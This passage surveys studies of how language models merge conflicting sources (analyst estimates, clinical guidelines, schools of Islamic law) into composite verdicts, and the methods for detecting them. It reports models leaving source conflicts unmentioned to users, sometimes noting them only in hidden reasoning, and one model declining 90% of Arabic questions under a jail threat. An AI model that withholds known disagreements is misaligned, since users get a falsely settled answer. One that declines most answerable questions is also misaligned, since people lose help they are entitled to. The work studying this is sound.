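Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure, and c is the average of the other sources' figures, about 82.3% in this case. The index is 1 if the model repeats the analyst's figure and 0 if it gives the others' average.

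| Model's estimate | Index | Does a source give this figure? |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1 | Yes, the analyst |
| 52% | 0.91 | No |
| 55% | 0.82 | No |
| 80% | 0.07 | Yes |
| 82.3% | 0 | No |
| 85% | −0.08 | Yes |

In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on "around 52-55%". None of the four sources gave this intermediate verdict, though it was close to the analyst's figure.

An index of 0 doesn't mean that the model followed a source, because the average of several figures is often a figure that no source gave. The study has six set-ups in which the analyst disagrees with all the other sources, with a high and a low version for each of three subjects. The other sources' average matches a figure that one of them gave in only one of the six.

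The study's averages also can't show how often models blended. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average index of 0.67 when the analyst disagreed with all the other sources and supported the estimate with impossible statistics. It could have reached that average by blending in every trial, or by repeating the analyst's figure in two thirds of trials and giving the others' average in the rest. Counting intermediate verdicts would require the models' estimates from each trial. The prompt also required a single number, so a model couldn't answer that the sources fell into two groups.

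Blending the four sources is reasonable in principle, since they all estimate the same fact, but the models weighted them badly. In some trials the analyst claimed, based on 2,400 accounts, that retention was between 48.97% and 49.03%. That range is far too narrow for a sample of that size, and a valid version of the message gave 46% to 52%. When asked to review the impossible claim by itself, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

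In the group chat, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. Opus 4.5's average index was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, while GPT-5.4's averages were 0.48 and 0.58, respectively. Telling the models to check the numbers made several of them trust the analyst less, but they also became more skeptical of valid statistics. A user who sees only the final estimate can't tell that a source gained influence by sounding technical.

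### A diet assembled from two sets of rules

For a patient with several diseases, a composite can be what the user wants. Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, tested nine models in October 2026. They invented 76 patients with one to three conditions, such as diabetes, kidney disease, obesity and gout, and asked each model for a diet plan in both English and Turkish. They told the models to consider all the patient's conditions together but named no guideline.

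The answer key was also a kind of composite. When guidelines gave different values, the accepted range covered both. A dietitian set the value if the guidelines left a choice open, and she reviewed all 53 rules behind the key, approving 49 and correcting four. Nobody has tested the rules against patients' outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that other targets could also be correct.

Sixty items on the grading checklists tested whether a plan resolved a conflict between guidelines as the key required. GPT-6.1 Sol fully satisfied 89% of these in English and 86% in Turkish, and Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 80% and 83%. GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 57% and 75%. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, satisfied 5% in English and none in Turkish, and two small models adapted for Turkish resolved no conflicts. A panel of language models graded the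 plans, and the dietitian agreed with it on 90% of the 300 items she checked without knowing which model had written the answer.

These scores don't show how a plan failed. It might have followed one disease's guideline and ignored the other, contradicted itself, or combined parts that don't belong together. Göz and colleagues cite an earlier study of a single complicated case in which three of ten chatbots advised both reducing and increasing protein.

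One example in the paper does look like a patchwork. The patient is a 46-year-old woman with obesity and kidney disease. People with her degree of kidney disease should limit protein, but people trying to lose weight often need more of it to preserve muscle. The table compares GPT-6 Luna's plan with the answer key and with the targets the study's formulas would give her for obesity alone.

| | Energy (kcal a day) | Protein (g a day) |
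|---|---|---|
| Obesity alone | 1,311–1,561 | 67–100 |
| Answer key for both conditions | 1,668–1,868 | 37–53 |
| GPT-6 Luna's plan | About 1,500 | About 50 |

GPT-6 Luna combined the protein limit for kidney disease with an energy target that fits only obesity. Under the study's rules, each number is acceptable for one of the patient's conditions, but the combination isn't acceptable for either. The two numbers are also linked. For kidney disease, the key sets a higher minimum for energy and calls for guarding against malnutrition, which is a greater danger when a patient eats little overall.

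All three graders accepted the protein target. None fully accepted the energy target, and two flagged it as a critical safety problem. The graders caught the fault, but the study recorded it as an energy target that was too low, not as a mismatch between the plan's parts. Without the adjusted energy target in the key, a grader checking each number against the guidelines could have accepted both targets.

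### Whether models mention the conflict

A composite does less harm if the user knows that the sources disagree. When Lee and colleagues asked models directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models mentioned a conflict or tension in 96% of their answers. But on ordinary tasks, they mentioned none in half of their answers and some tension in another 43%. They stated in only 7% that they couldn't fully satisfy both roles.

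Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, found a similar silence in larger models. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, which are newer than most of the models in Lee and colleagues' study. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then gave the models documents arguing for a wrong answer.

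In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the document's answer to these questions. Across this test and two older sets of questions, only about a third of the responses told the user that the document conflicted with what the model had learned in training. These responses were much more likely to keep the correct answer, though some still adopted the false claim. Pradhan and Goley saw this in their group chats too, where models that questioned an impossible statistic usually endorsed its source anyway.

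The conflict sometimes appeared only in a model's reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning than in the explanation given to the user. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so a user could receive an answer that looks settled even though the reasoning mentioned a disagreement.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They also attributed claims less clearly when the document was more formal. Both findings are worrying for clinical guidelines, which are formal and plausible. However, the documents in this experiment were false, so a model might treat a disagreement between two respected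 medical societies differently.

The multiple-choice test can't detect a composite because every answer is the correct option, the document's option or something else. A composite could appear in the realistic tasks, but the researchers didn't look for one. They did check whether a reader could tell the document's claims from the model's own, which is part of what an openly labeled composite requires.

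### No direct count of patchwork verdicts

Nobody in medicine or computer science appears to have published an experiment that directly counts composite verdicts. The table shows what the main studies recorded.

| Study | Following one source | Blending | Keeping views separate | Mentioning the conflict | Patchworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bazerbachi and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
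| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on one scale | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pradhan and Goley | As an average | As an average | No | Only doubts about statistics | No |
| Göz and colleagues | No | Only whether the plan matched the key | No | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | Only whether claims had clear sources | Yes | No |

The closest thing to a count of composite verdicts comes from *Evidotes* (2026), a study of a tool that adds research findings and other patients' experiences to health posts. The tool generated 293 claims, each with quotations from its sources. Seven claims remained after the other checks, and five of those merged information from several sources, so no single quotation could confirm them. One stated that the cancer drug Xeloda "can stabilize disease progression, which is crucial for managing pancreatic cancer." This claim combined a Reddit post about the need for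 treatment with a research article on how aggressive the cancer is, and neither source alone supported the word "crucial."

A reviewer judged the merged claims medically accurate. The claims are also statements of fact, so they are weak evidence of how often models combine incompatible recommendations. But they confirm that a language model can make a claim that none of its sources makes, even when it quotes those sources correctly.

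*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related error, "amalgamated hallucinations", in which an answer wrongly merges separate facts or conditions from a prompt. A composite verdict need not involve this error, since every recommendation in it can be genuine.

Bazerbachi and colleagues' data could provide a first count of composite verdicts. They defined conflicts by whether to scan, which scan to use, when, and how, so graders could record which guideline each part of MedGemma's 11 unmatched answers agrees with. This would work only where the two guidelines differ on at least two of those points. A larger test could use questions on which the madhhabs disagree, because jurists have recorded each school's rulings in detail for centuries.

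## Tests of language models on Islamic law

Researchers have asked language models thousands of questions about the madhhabs' rulings, but almost always one at a time. The results show how well models know each school and which school they follow when nobody names one. They show less about whether a model's answers about the same prayer or marriage would fit together.

The largest test, *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), gave 26 models 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, 4,000 of them on Islamic law. The law questions come from Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's encyclopedia of the four main Sunni schools. Language models extracted the rulings and wrote the questions, and a professor at al-Azhar checked a sample of 213. The professor rejected three, two of them because they credited a ruling to the wrong school.

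Of the law questions, 3,200 have a single right answer. Gemini 3 Flash got 89.1% of these right, Claude Opus 4.5 72.7%, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo 45.2%. Some questions ask for a particular school's ruling. One asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation, which is that it is a duty of the community as a whole. The wrong options include the Maliki view that it is only recommended and the Hanbali view that it is a duty for each individual.

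A model can be wrong by giving a genuine ruling from another school. Abdelaal and colleagues describe this as a recurring error but don't count how often it happened. One such answer is a misattribution, and it can lead to a composite verdict if the user combines it with correct answers about the same act.

### Why an even choice among schools is risky

The other 800 law questions name no school, and each of the four options is a different school's ruling. Models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't explain that the schools disagree. Abdelaal and colleagues counted how often each model chose each school and treated 25% for each as unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to this. Assuming all 800 answers were counted, its reported result puts every school's share within one percentage point of 25%.

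One concern is that a Maliki who asks a chatbot for guidance will get mostly Hanbali rulings. Choosing evenly among the four Sunni schools would help this user only a little, since three quarters of the answers would still come from other schools. It would also make the answers more mixed.

Suppose a user asks n questions, and for each one the model picks one of four schools independently and with equal probability. The first answer can come from any school, and each later answer has a one in four chance of matching it. The probability that all the answers come from one school is therefore (1/4)^(n−1), or 1 in 16 for three questions. The table compares this with two models that favor one school and divide the remaining answers equally among the others.

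| Number of questions | Even choice | One school chosen 35.6% of the time | One school chosen 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 81% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 73% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 66% |

If a model chooses each school with the same probability on every question, its answers are least likely to all come from one school when it favors none of them. But the moderate bias in the middle column, the level reported for GPT-5.1, barely raises that likelihood. Only a very strong preference for one school would keep most sets of answers within a single school.

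The calculation depends on assumptions that the test can't confirm. The models ran at a setting meant to make them give the same answer every time, so any randomness comes from which questions a user happens to ask. A model could also choose evenly among the schools overall while following the Hanafis on every question about prayer and the Malikis on every question about marriage, so its answers about any one prayer would all come from one school. In a real conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and may stay with the school it started with.

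The formula also assumes that all four schools give different rulings, which is often false. One of the test's sample questions asks whether a previously married woman can marry without a guardian. The Hanafi option allows it and the other three make the marriage invalid, so an even choice among schools would give "invalid" three times out of four.

A second question could ask whether the marriage needs witnesses. Two independent answers would come from the same school only a quarter of the time. But if only the Malikis do without witnesses, the one combination that every school rejects is a marriage with neither guardian nor witnesses. It requires the Hanafi answer about the guardian and the Maliki answer about witnesses, which happens 1/4 × 1/4 of the time, or about 6%. The rest of the time, at least one school accepts both answers.

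### A conflict in the bias figures

The published bias figures also have a problem. Abdelaal and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which measures how far a model's choices are from an even split. Because they tested 26 models, they set a strict threshold, a chi-squared value of about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it, with 16.06.

But they also report that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. Out of 800 answers, that is about 285, when an even split would give 200. Even if the other three schools shared the remaining answers equally, the chi-squared value would be

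85²/200 + 3 × (28.3²/200) ≈ 48

This is far above the threshold. The Arabic models that chose Hanafi rulings 32% to 33% of the time should also have passed, since a 32% share gives at least 21.

The figures for GPT-5.1 would be consistent if fewer than about 250 of its answers counted, and some other results do seem to come from a smaller set. The benchmark has 780 questions that compare schools, but 25 of the 26 models' published scores on these match a whole number of correct answers out of 35. Abdelaal and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their ranking of models by bias is unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash's choices would be close to even whether the full set or a smaller one was counted.

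### Asking for one school's ruling

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognizes a ruling, but users usually need it to produce one. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this, using 120 questions, mostly about worship. The dataset, FiqhQA, gives each of the four schools' answers in both Arabic and English, for a total of 960 items. The researchers took the rulings from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked six models to answer according to a particular school. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a tenth of them.

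The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models. Fanar is a small model built for Arabic and English.

| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki | All, English | All, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did best on Hanafi law because more Hanafi material is available online. They knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several of its entries, so the Hanafi answer key may be more accurate than the others. A more accurate key can't be the whole explanation, because Fanar did no better on Hanafi questions than on most others.

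Naming a school doesn't guarantee a complete answer from it. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would answer three out of three English questions about Maliki law correctly only about 5% of the time. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily come from another school. FiqhQA has all four schools' answers to every question, so a researcher could check whether each wrong Maliki answer matches the Hanafi, Shafi'i or Hanbali one. Atif and colleagues did not report this comparison.

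A model can also mix schools by confusing their vocabulary. Hanafis give *wajib* a special meaning, while other schools use it as a synonym for *fard*, the usual word for an obligation. A model could repeat a Hanafi ruling word for word and then explain *wajib* using another school's definition. The grading instructions didn't account for these differences.

It is safer for a model to answer "I don't know" than to fill a gap in its advice with another school's ruling. On a tenth of the questions, the researchers told models to answer "I don't know" if they had any doubt, and threatened them with jail. Gemini then declined 90% of the questions in Arabic and got only 1% wrong, while GPT-4o declined none in English and got about 45% wrong.

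### Longer legal reasoning

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covered more schools and harder tasks. Its 718 questions come from 38 legal texts of the four main Sunni schools, the Zahiri school and two Shia schools. GPT-5 scored highest of nine models, with 67.65% overall when the prompt included worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, with 30.96%.

Very few questions in this test concern combinations of rulings. The largest group, 267 questions, asks whether a particular book discusses a particular concept. Only five questions compare schools, and the published sample compares Abu Hanifa with Abu Yusuf, who both belong to the Hanafi school.

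The overall score is a simple average of 13 task scores, so the task with five questions counts as much as the one with 267. Worked examples raised GPT-5's correct answers on the five-question task from one to three. That alone added about three points to its overall score, which rose by only 2.23 points in total, from 65.42% to 67.65%.

The questions that ask for a list of conditions are more relevant, because a contract is valid in a school only if it meets all of that school's conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on these, at 56%. One question contained the false premise that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight.

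The grading model classified the extra conditions as hallucinations, or invented content, but it did not have to check whether another school requires them. If one does, the list mixes conditions from different schools.

The test also included 15 questions that assign a book to the wrong school. For example, models were asked how *Bada'i al-Sana'i*, a well-known Hanafi work, reflects Maliki methods. Across all 51 questions with false assumptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the assumption about 8% of the time when given worked examples, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted it 86% of the time. A user who has confused two schools may therefore get an answer that builds on the confusion.

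The leading models in all three tests have since been superseded. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are older than the GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used in the October diet study. Current models probably know more Islamic law than these scores suggest. Greater knowledge wouldn't stop a model from mixing schools when a user names none, since mixing them accurately requires knowing several schools' rulings.

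*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) takes its legal questions from six works by Shafi'i authors. These questions can test how well a model knows that school, but not how it chooses among schools.

### Audits of chatbot answers

Audits of ordinary chatbot answers are closer to what users see. Akbar, Hussain and colleagues collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI for *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026). Participants in Australia and Britain chose their own tools and asked questions from a list of 50. The researchers based their conclusions on the half of the list with more complete responses.

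The chatbots agreed most on general guidance. They repeatedly advised users confused by conflicting scholars to follow qualified scholars, be consistent and not shop for fatwas. They disagreed on whether music is allowed. Some answers prohibited it, some allowed it for spiritual purposes, and the most common answer allowed it under conditions. Conditional permission isn't necessarily a composite, because a single scholar can hold that whole view.

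Akbar and colleagues also list "merged scholarly views" as a common fault, meaning that an answer combined different opinions without attributing each one to a scholar or school. This is the most direct report of mixing in any of these studies, but it includes no count, and a merged answer might still match one school's position.

Akbar and colleagues included a question about ablution, "What breaks wudu?", which covers the rulings on touch and bleeding in the standard example of talfiq. The Australian answers discussed the schools' differences on both points, while the British answers were shorter and more general. They don't report whether any answer combined one school's ruling on touch with another's ruling on bleeding.

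Other audits found different faults. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, with 14 published fatwas on yoga. It reported that ChatGPT answered six of the questions correctly and failed on eight, with a systematic bias toward permissiveness. This bias isn't evidence of talfiq, because a lenient answer can come entirely from one lenient scholar. An assessment of five specialist Islamic chatbots on 80 legal questions found misattributed texts and inconsistent responses, but inconsistency doesn't prove that the chatbots mixed schools either.

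Holm's *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies* tested language models on three questions, one of which was whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims drink alcohol in a Muslim-majority country. ChatGPT answered that it does under certain conditions, and DeepSeek answered that it doesn't. Both cited the same book, Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*. A citation to a respected work of one school is therefore weak evidence that the answer comes from that school.

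In *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, Ahmad (2025) warns of "sectarian drift", in which chatbots blend Sunni and Shia law, or the Sunni schools, without telling users. The warning is plausible, since models do confuse schools and merge opinions. But Ahmad doesn't measure how often blending happens, and the researchers who ran these tests and audits don't report checking any chatbot answer against every school and finding that all of them would reject it.

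### What separate questions miss

Scoring each answer separately can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a Maliki asks two models three linked questions about one prayer, and the Hanafi and Maliki rulings differ on all three.

| | School behind each answer | Correct for a Maliki | Does a school hold all three answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Hanafi, Hanafi, Hanafi | 0 of 3 | Yes, the Hanafi school |
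| Model 2 | Maliki, Maliki, Hanafi | 2 of 3 | Possibly none |

Model 2 scores higher, but its advice might produce a prayer that no school accepts. Model 1 misreports Maliki law completely, yet its advice is valid for a Hanafi. Two models with the same accuracy could also differ in this way, depending on whether each model's errors on one act all come from the same school.

Tests that ask single questions also don't show how a model responds when the user argues back. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for advice on a moral dilemma and then pressed for a different answer. Telling the model that the user was a practicing believer was enough to get a faithful first answer, but not to make the model keep to it under pressure. In a conversation about Islamic law, a model could begin with one school's rulings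 and then change its answer on one point, leaving the rest of its advice the same. The test's 140 Sunni dilemmas can't show how often this happens, because the judges compare the advice with guidance drawn from a collection of the Prophet's sayings, not with the rulings of a particular madhhab.

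## Methods for detecting and avoiding composite verdicts

Scoring an answer one part at a time also hides composites when each part is checked against a source. Software that checks a language model's facts usually splits the answer into small claims, looks for a source that supports each one, and reports the share of claims with support. Advice to have a mammogram every two years from age 45 therefore gets a perfect score, because one real guideline supports the interval and another supports the starting age.

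### Why every citation can be correct

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually strict citation check on medical answers. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. The best model, GPT-5 mini, met the full standard for 78.3% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

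The judge checked each claim separately, using only the question and that claim's quotations. A model could therefore score 100% while combining a threshold from one guideline with a target from another.

A composite verdict can pass a check of the whole sentence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for a sentence with two clauses and two sources. The sources together should support both clauses, and each citation should add some support. "Start at 45 and have a mammogram every two years" passes this test if it cites the society for the age and the Task Force for the interval.

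Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, showed how much a checker can miss when it ignores the relations between claims. They rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes to imply false causes, without changing any individual event. FactScore, a widely used tool that checks each fact separately, rated the correct summary above the rearranged one 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text, did best at 64.2%. These are old models, and the order of events in a story differs from the fit between two recommendations. But in both cases the error is in how the claims relate, so splitting them apart removes the evidence of it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves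 its truth.

Summarizing software can also create a composite before any checking starts. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) warns that a program may merge claims that aren't equivalent, so that the cited source contains a slightly different claim. If a program merged the society's "every other year from 55" with the Task Force's "every two years from 40", it could cite both bodies for "every two years" at any age.

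### A test of the whole answer

A better check compares the complete answer with each source's complete position. The steps below combine al-Nabulsi's argument from asking each mufti about the entire act, the tables used in judgment aggregation, and the American Law Institute's limits on separating connected rules. Nobody appears to have measured how well these steps work together.

1. Choose the sources, and split the answer into decisions. Keep every condition, such as the patient's age or risk, attached to the decision it limits.
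2. For each decision, record whether each source accepts it, rejects it or doesn't address it, and note the passage that shows this.
3. Look for one source that accepts every decision. Then check that it accepts them together, since a source can offer two options without accepting a mixture of them.
4. If there is no such source, ask whether the issues are linked: would a source that had to give way on one decision change its advice on the others?
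5. Decide whether the composite is tolerated, unaddressed or rejected, and tell the user.

For a woman at average risk, having a mammogram every two years from age 45 involves three decisions, because some of the sources' advice changes at 45 and again at 55.

| Decision | USPSTF | American Cancer Society | American College of Radiology; National Comprehensive Cancer Network | American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists |
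|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mammograms from 40 to 44 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Every two years from 45 to 54 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Every two years from 55 to 74 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Every row contains a "Yes", but no column contains only "Yes", so the schedule combines advice from different bodies and none of them endorses all of it. Without the ages in the table, the American Cancer Society would seem to accept both "start at 45" and "every two years".

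The result also depends on which sources the tester includes. Adding the European Breast Guidelines, for example, would give the schedule a source that endorses it up to age 69. A tester who keeps adding sources until one agrees can find support for many composite verdicts. It is safer to choose sources by their relevance to the user before looking at the answer, and to report the list with the result.

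The schedule is probably a tolerated composite, because the two issues are only loosely linked and the society would probably allow the longer interval. A chatbot could mention the schedule if it also said that neither body recommends it and that it means fewer mammograms before 55 than either guideline.

### Silent sources, divided schools and mistaken judges

Many cells in such a table will be blank because guidelines don't cover everything. A blank cell isn't a rejection, but counting it as acceptance would credit a panel with endorsing a plan it never considered. If blanks count against endorsement, nearly every plan for a patient with several diseases will fail, including good ones. Failing to find an endorsing source is therefore a reason to examine how the parts fit together, but it doesn't by itself show that the answer is bad.

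Disagreement within a school causes a different problem. If a tester records the Hanafi school as accepting whatever Abu Hanifa or Abu Yusuf accepted, an answer could get a complete column even though neither man accepted all of it. If the tester instead gives each jurist a separate column, a standard Hanafi manual that draws on both could fail. A workable compromise is to give each text issued as a complete set of rules, such as a particular manual or a dated edition of a guideline, its own column.

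A language model that fills in the table will make mistakes. Suppose it gets each cell right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. If a source endorses an answer with three decisions, the model will misread at least one cell in that source's column about 14% of the time and could miss the endorsement. For the mammogram schedule, three of the four columns contain a single "No", and the model has about a 13% chance of turning at least one of those columns into all "Yes".

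Accuracy may also be lower on difficult cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that a threshold set to catch 90% of easy bad citations caught only 37% of harder ones that people had labeled as unsupported. Judges can also be too strict, which would lead them to report composites that don't exist. *Peerify* (2026) examined 150 errors that models made on claims their sources supported. In 91.3% of them, the model either hadn't received the right passage or had demanded too exact a match, for example by marking a claim down because the passage didn't repeat a number.

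In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied errors similar to those a composite verdict can hide. They wrote false scientific claims in which the most prominent part was true but a less obvious condition was false. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims about charts but only 60.6% of these. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell less, from 92.5% to 87.7%. Telling Gemini to list every part of a claim before judging it made it stricter about both true and false claims, but no better at telling them apart.

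Giving the models the relevant facts separately didn't consistently help either, but explaining how the facts combined helped on clinical reports and tables of results. This suggests dividing the work of the whole-answer test. A model can find the passages and propose entries for the table, ordinary software can search for a complete column, and an expert can judge whether the issues are linked.

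### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, built a tool that keeps the sources separate. It splits an answer into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. One score is the share of claims with a conflict. The other is the average, over all claims, of

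contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better because they mean the answer makes fewer or less disputed claims. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the tool was right about whether a claim had a conflict in 93.5% of 2,293 test examples. The researchers also had three models write reports from web pages that disagreed. About half of the claims in these reports had conflicts, and instructions to hedge and name sources barely changed that share.

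Telling a model about the conflicts can improve its answers. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with ordinary web search, 86.8% when prompted to pay attention to the evidence, and 89.0% when it was shown the conflicts and allowed to revise its answer.

But neither score measures whether a source endorses the whole answer. The table applies both scores to two mammogram schedules, using only the Task Force's and the American Cancer Society's guidelines. It also applies them to a plan for several diseases in which each guideline covers only its own drugs.

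| Answer | Claims with a conflict | Average share of contradicting documents | Does a source endorse the whole answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 45, yearly until 55 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 | Yes, the society |
| Start at 45, every two years until 55 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Drugs from several single-disease guidelines | None | 0 | No |

The society's own schedule gets the same scores as the composite, and the untested mixture of drugs gets a perfect score. The result can also depend on how the software divides the answer. ConflictScore counts partial support as support to avoid penalizing careful statements with exceptions. If the software left "every two years from 45" as one claim, it could count the society's support for the age and the Task Force's support for the interval as support for the whole claim, and find no conflict.

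The opposite problem affects answers that present each source separately. "A recommends X, and B recommends Y" can be counted as two disputed claims and get a high (bad) score, even though it reports the disagreement accurately. The researchers suggest this may be why their most detailed instructions to name sources didn't reliably lower the scores.

### Guidelines as logical rules

Xie and Du found conflicts between the Chinese SGLT2 guidelines by translating them into logic. Language models matched each drug and disease to a standard medical code, turned the conditions into statements that are true or false of a patient, and wrote each recommendation as a rule linking conditions to an action. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then checked each pair of rules. If one patient could meet the conditions of both rules and their advice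 was opposite, the system reported a conflict.

On a benchmark of 226 pairs of rules, the system found 90% of the 97 conflicts, while GPT-5 found 19%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts found with the share of reported conflicts that were real, was 0.861, compared with 0.298 for GPT-5. The comparison probably favors the system, because the researchers built the benchmark from the system's output and had clinicians correct it, so conflicts the system had missed were unlikely to be included.

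The translation was the weaker step. A reviewer judged 80.1% of 565 rules completely correct. More than half of the errors came from lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" became a rule for everyone, including people without type 2 diabetes.

The solver checks whether rules contradict each other, but it doesn't compare an answer with its sources. It would find no contradiction between starting mammograms at 45 and having them every two years, because a woman can do both. The same technique could perform the whole-answer test if someone wrote each guideline as a separate set of rules and had the solver check whether the answer satisfied any complete set. Xie and Du instead hope to use the technique to rewrite inconsistent guidelines into coherent ones. The rewritten guidelines would be new composites and would need expert approval.

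### A register of known disagreements

Chen's ARCagent answers questions about ME/CFS using a hand-built list of four disagreements, over graded exercise, CBT, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness. When a question contains a phrase linked to one of these, the system checks which guidelines its retrieved passages come from. If those guidelines conflict, it instructs the language model to report both positions and name their sources.

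ARCagent scored 92.5% on questions about conflicts, against 86.2% for a simpler variant that also used retrieval. Five general-purpose models scored between 87.6% and 90.4% on the same questions, so the simpler variant did worse than all of them, and ARCagent beat the best by only 2.1 points. In the main example, Chen writes that the plain model treated graded exercise as an established approach, but in the answer printed beside this claim, the model wrote that major guidelines don't recommend it. The model did leave out the German institute's different view, which is a smaller fault.

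The scores show how many expected points an answer contained, but an answer could describe both guidelines correctly and still end with a treatment plan that neither accepts. The register also covers only disagreements that someone has entered. When a question doesn't match any of the register's phrases, the system ranks passages about conflicts lower, so a user who words a question unexpectedly may not hear about the disagreement.

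### Five ways to answer

A chatbot can avoid an unmarked composite in several ways. The table shows how each would work for a woman who asks when to have mammograms.

| Approach | What the chatbot does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one named source | Gives the Task Force's schedule and says whose it is | The choice may only reflect which source is best known |
| Give each complete answer | Lists the schedules and names the bodies behind each | She has more to read and must choose |
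| Ask which source applies | Asks whether her doctor or insurer follows a particular guideline | She may not know |
| Label a new synthesis | Suggests a combination and says that no body recommends it | No panel has weighed it or will update it |
| Decline | Refers her to a doctor | She gets no immediate help |

The best direct evidence for following one source comes from *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), which tested a system that plans treatment from clinical guidelines. The system normally uses fixed rules to select one of nine guidelines. When researchers gave the language model all nine instead, its agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by 15.7 points. Letting a language model choose the guideline lowered agreement by 4.7 points. The model did better with one guideline than with all nine, though the larger drop could come from blending guidelines or just from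 having more text to search.

The choice of source shouldn't be left to the model's defaults. Models mostly gave American advice on brain scans by default, so committing to one source would usually have meant an American one. An explicit rule based on the user's country, insurer or school avoids this, especially if the system also supplies the guideline's full text. Following a single source also rules out compromises between sources, including trades on separable issues that would serve both better.

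### Presenting several complete answers

Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to make language models reflect the variety of people's views, and have studied answers that present several positions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguished three goals. Under *Overton pluralism*, a model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. Under *steerable pluralism*, it faithfully follows a perspective someone specifies. Under *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

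Overton pluralism comes closest to setting out each source's answer. Distributional pluralism can produce composites if the model draws each answer separately, just as choosing evenly among the madhhabs can. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show how good overall figures can hide errors. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A, a model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%. In their survey, only four of the 29 studies that tied a pluralistic goal to a defined group of people tested Overton pluralism.

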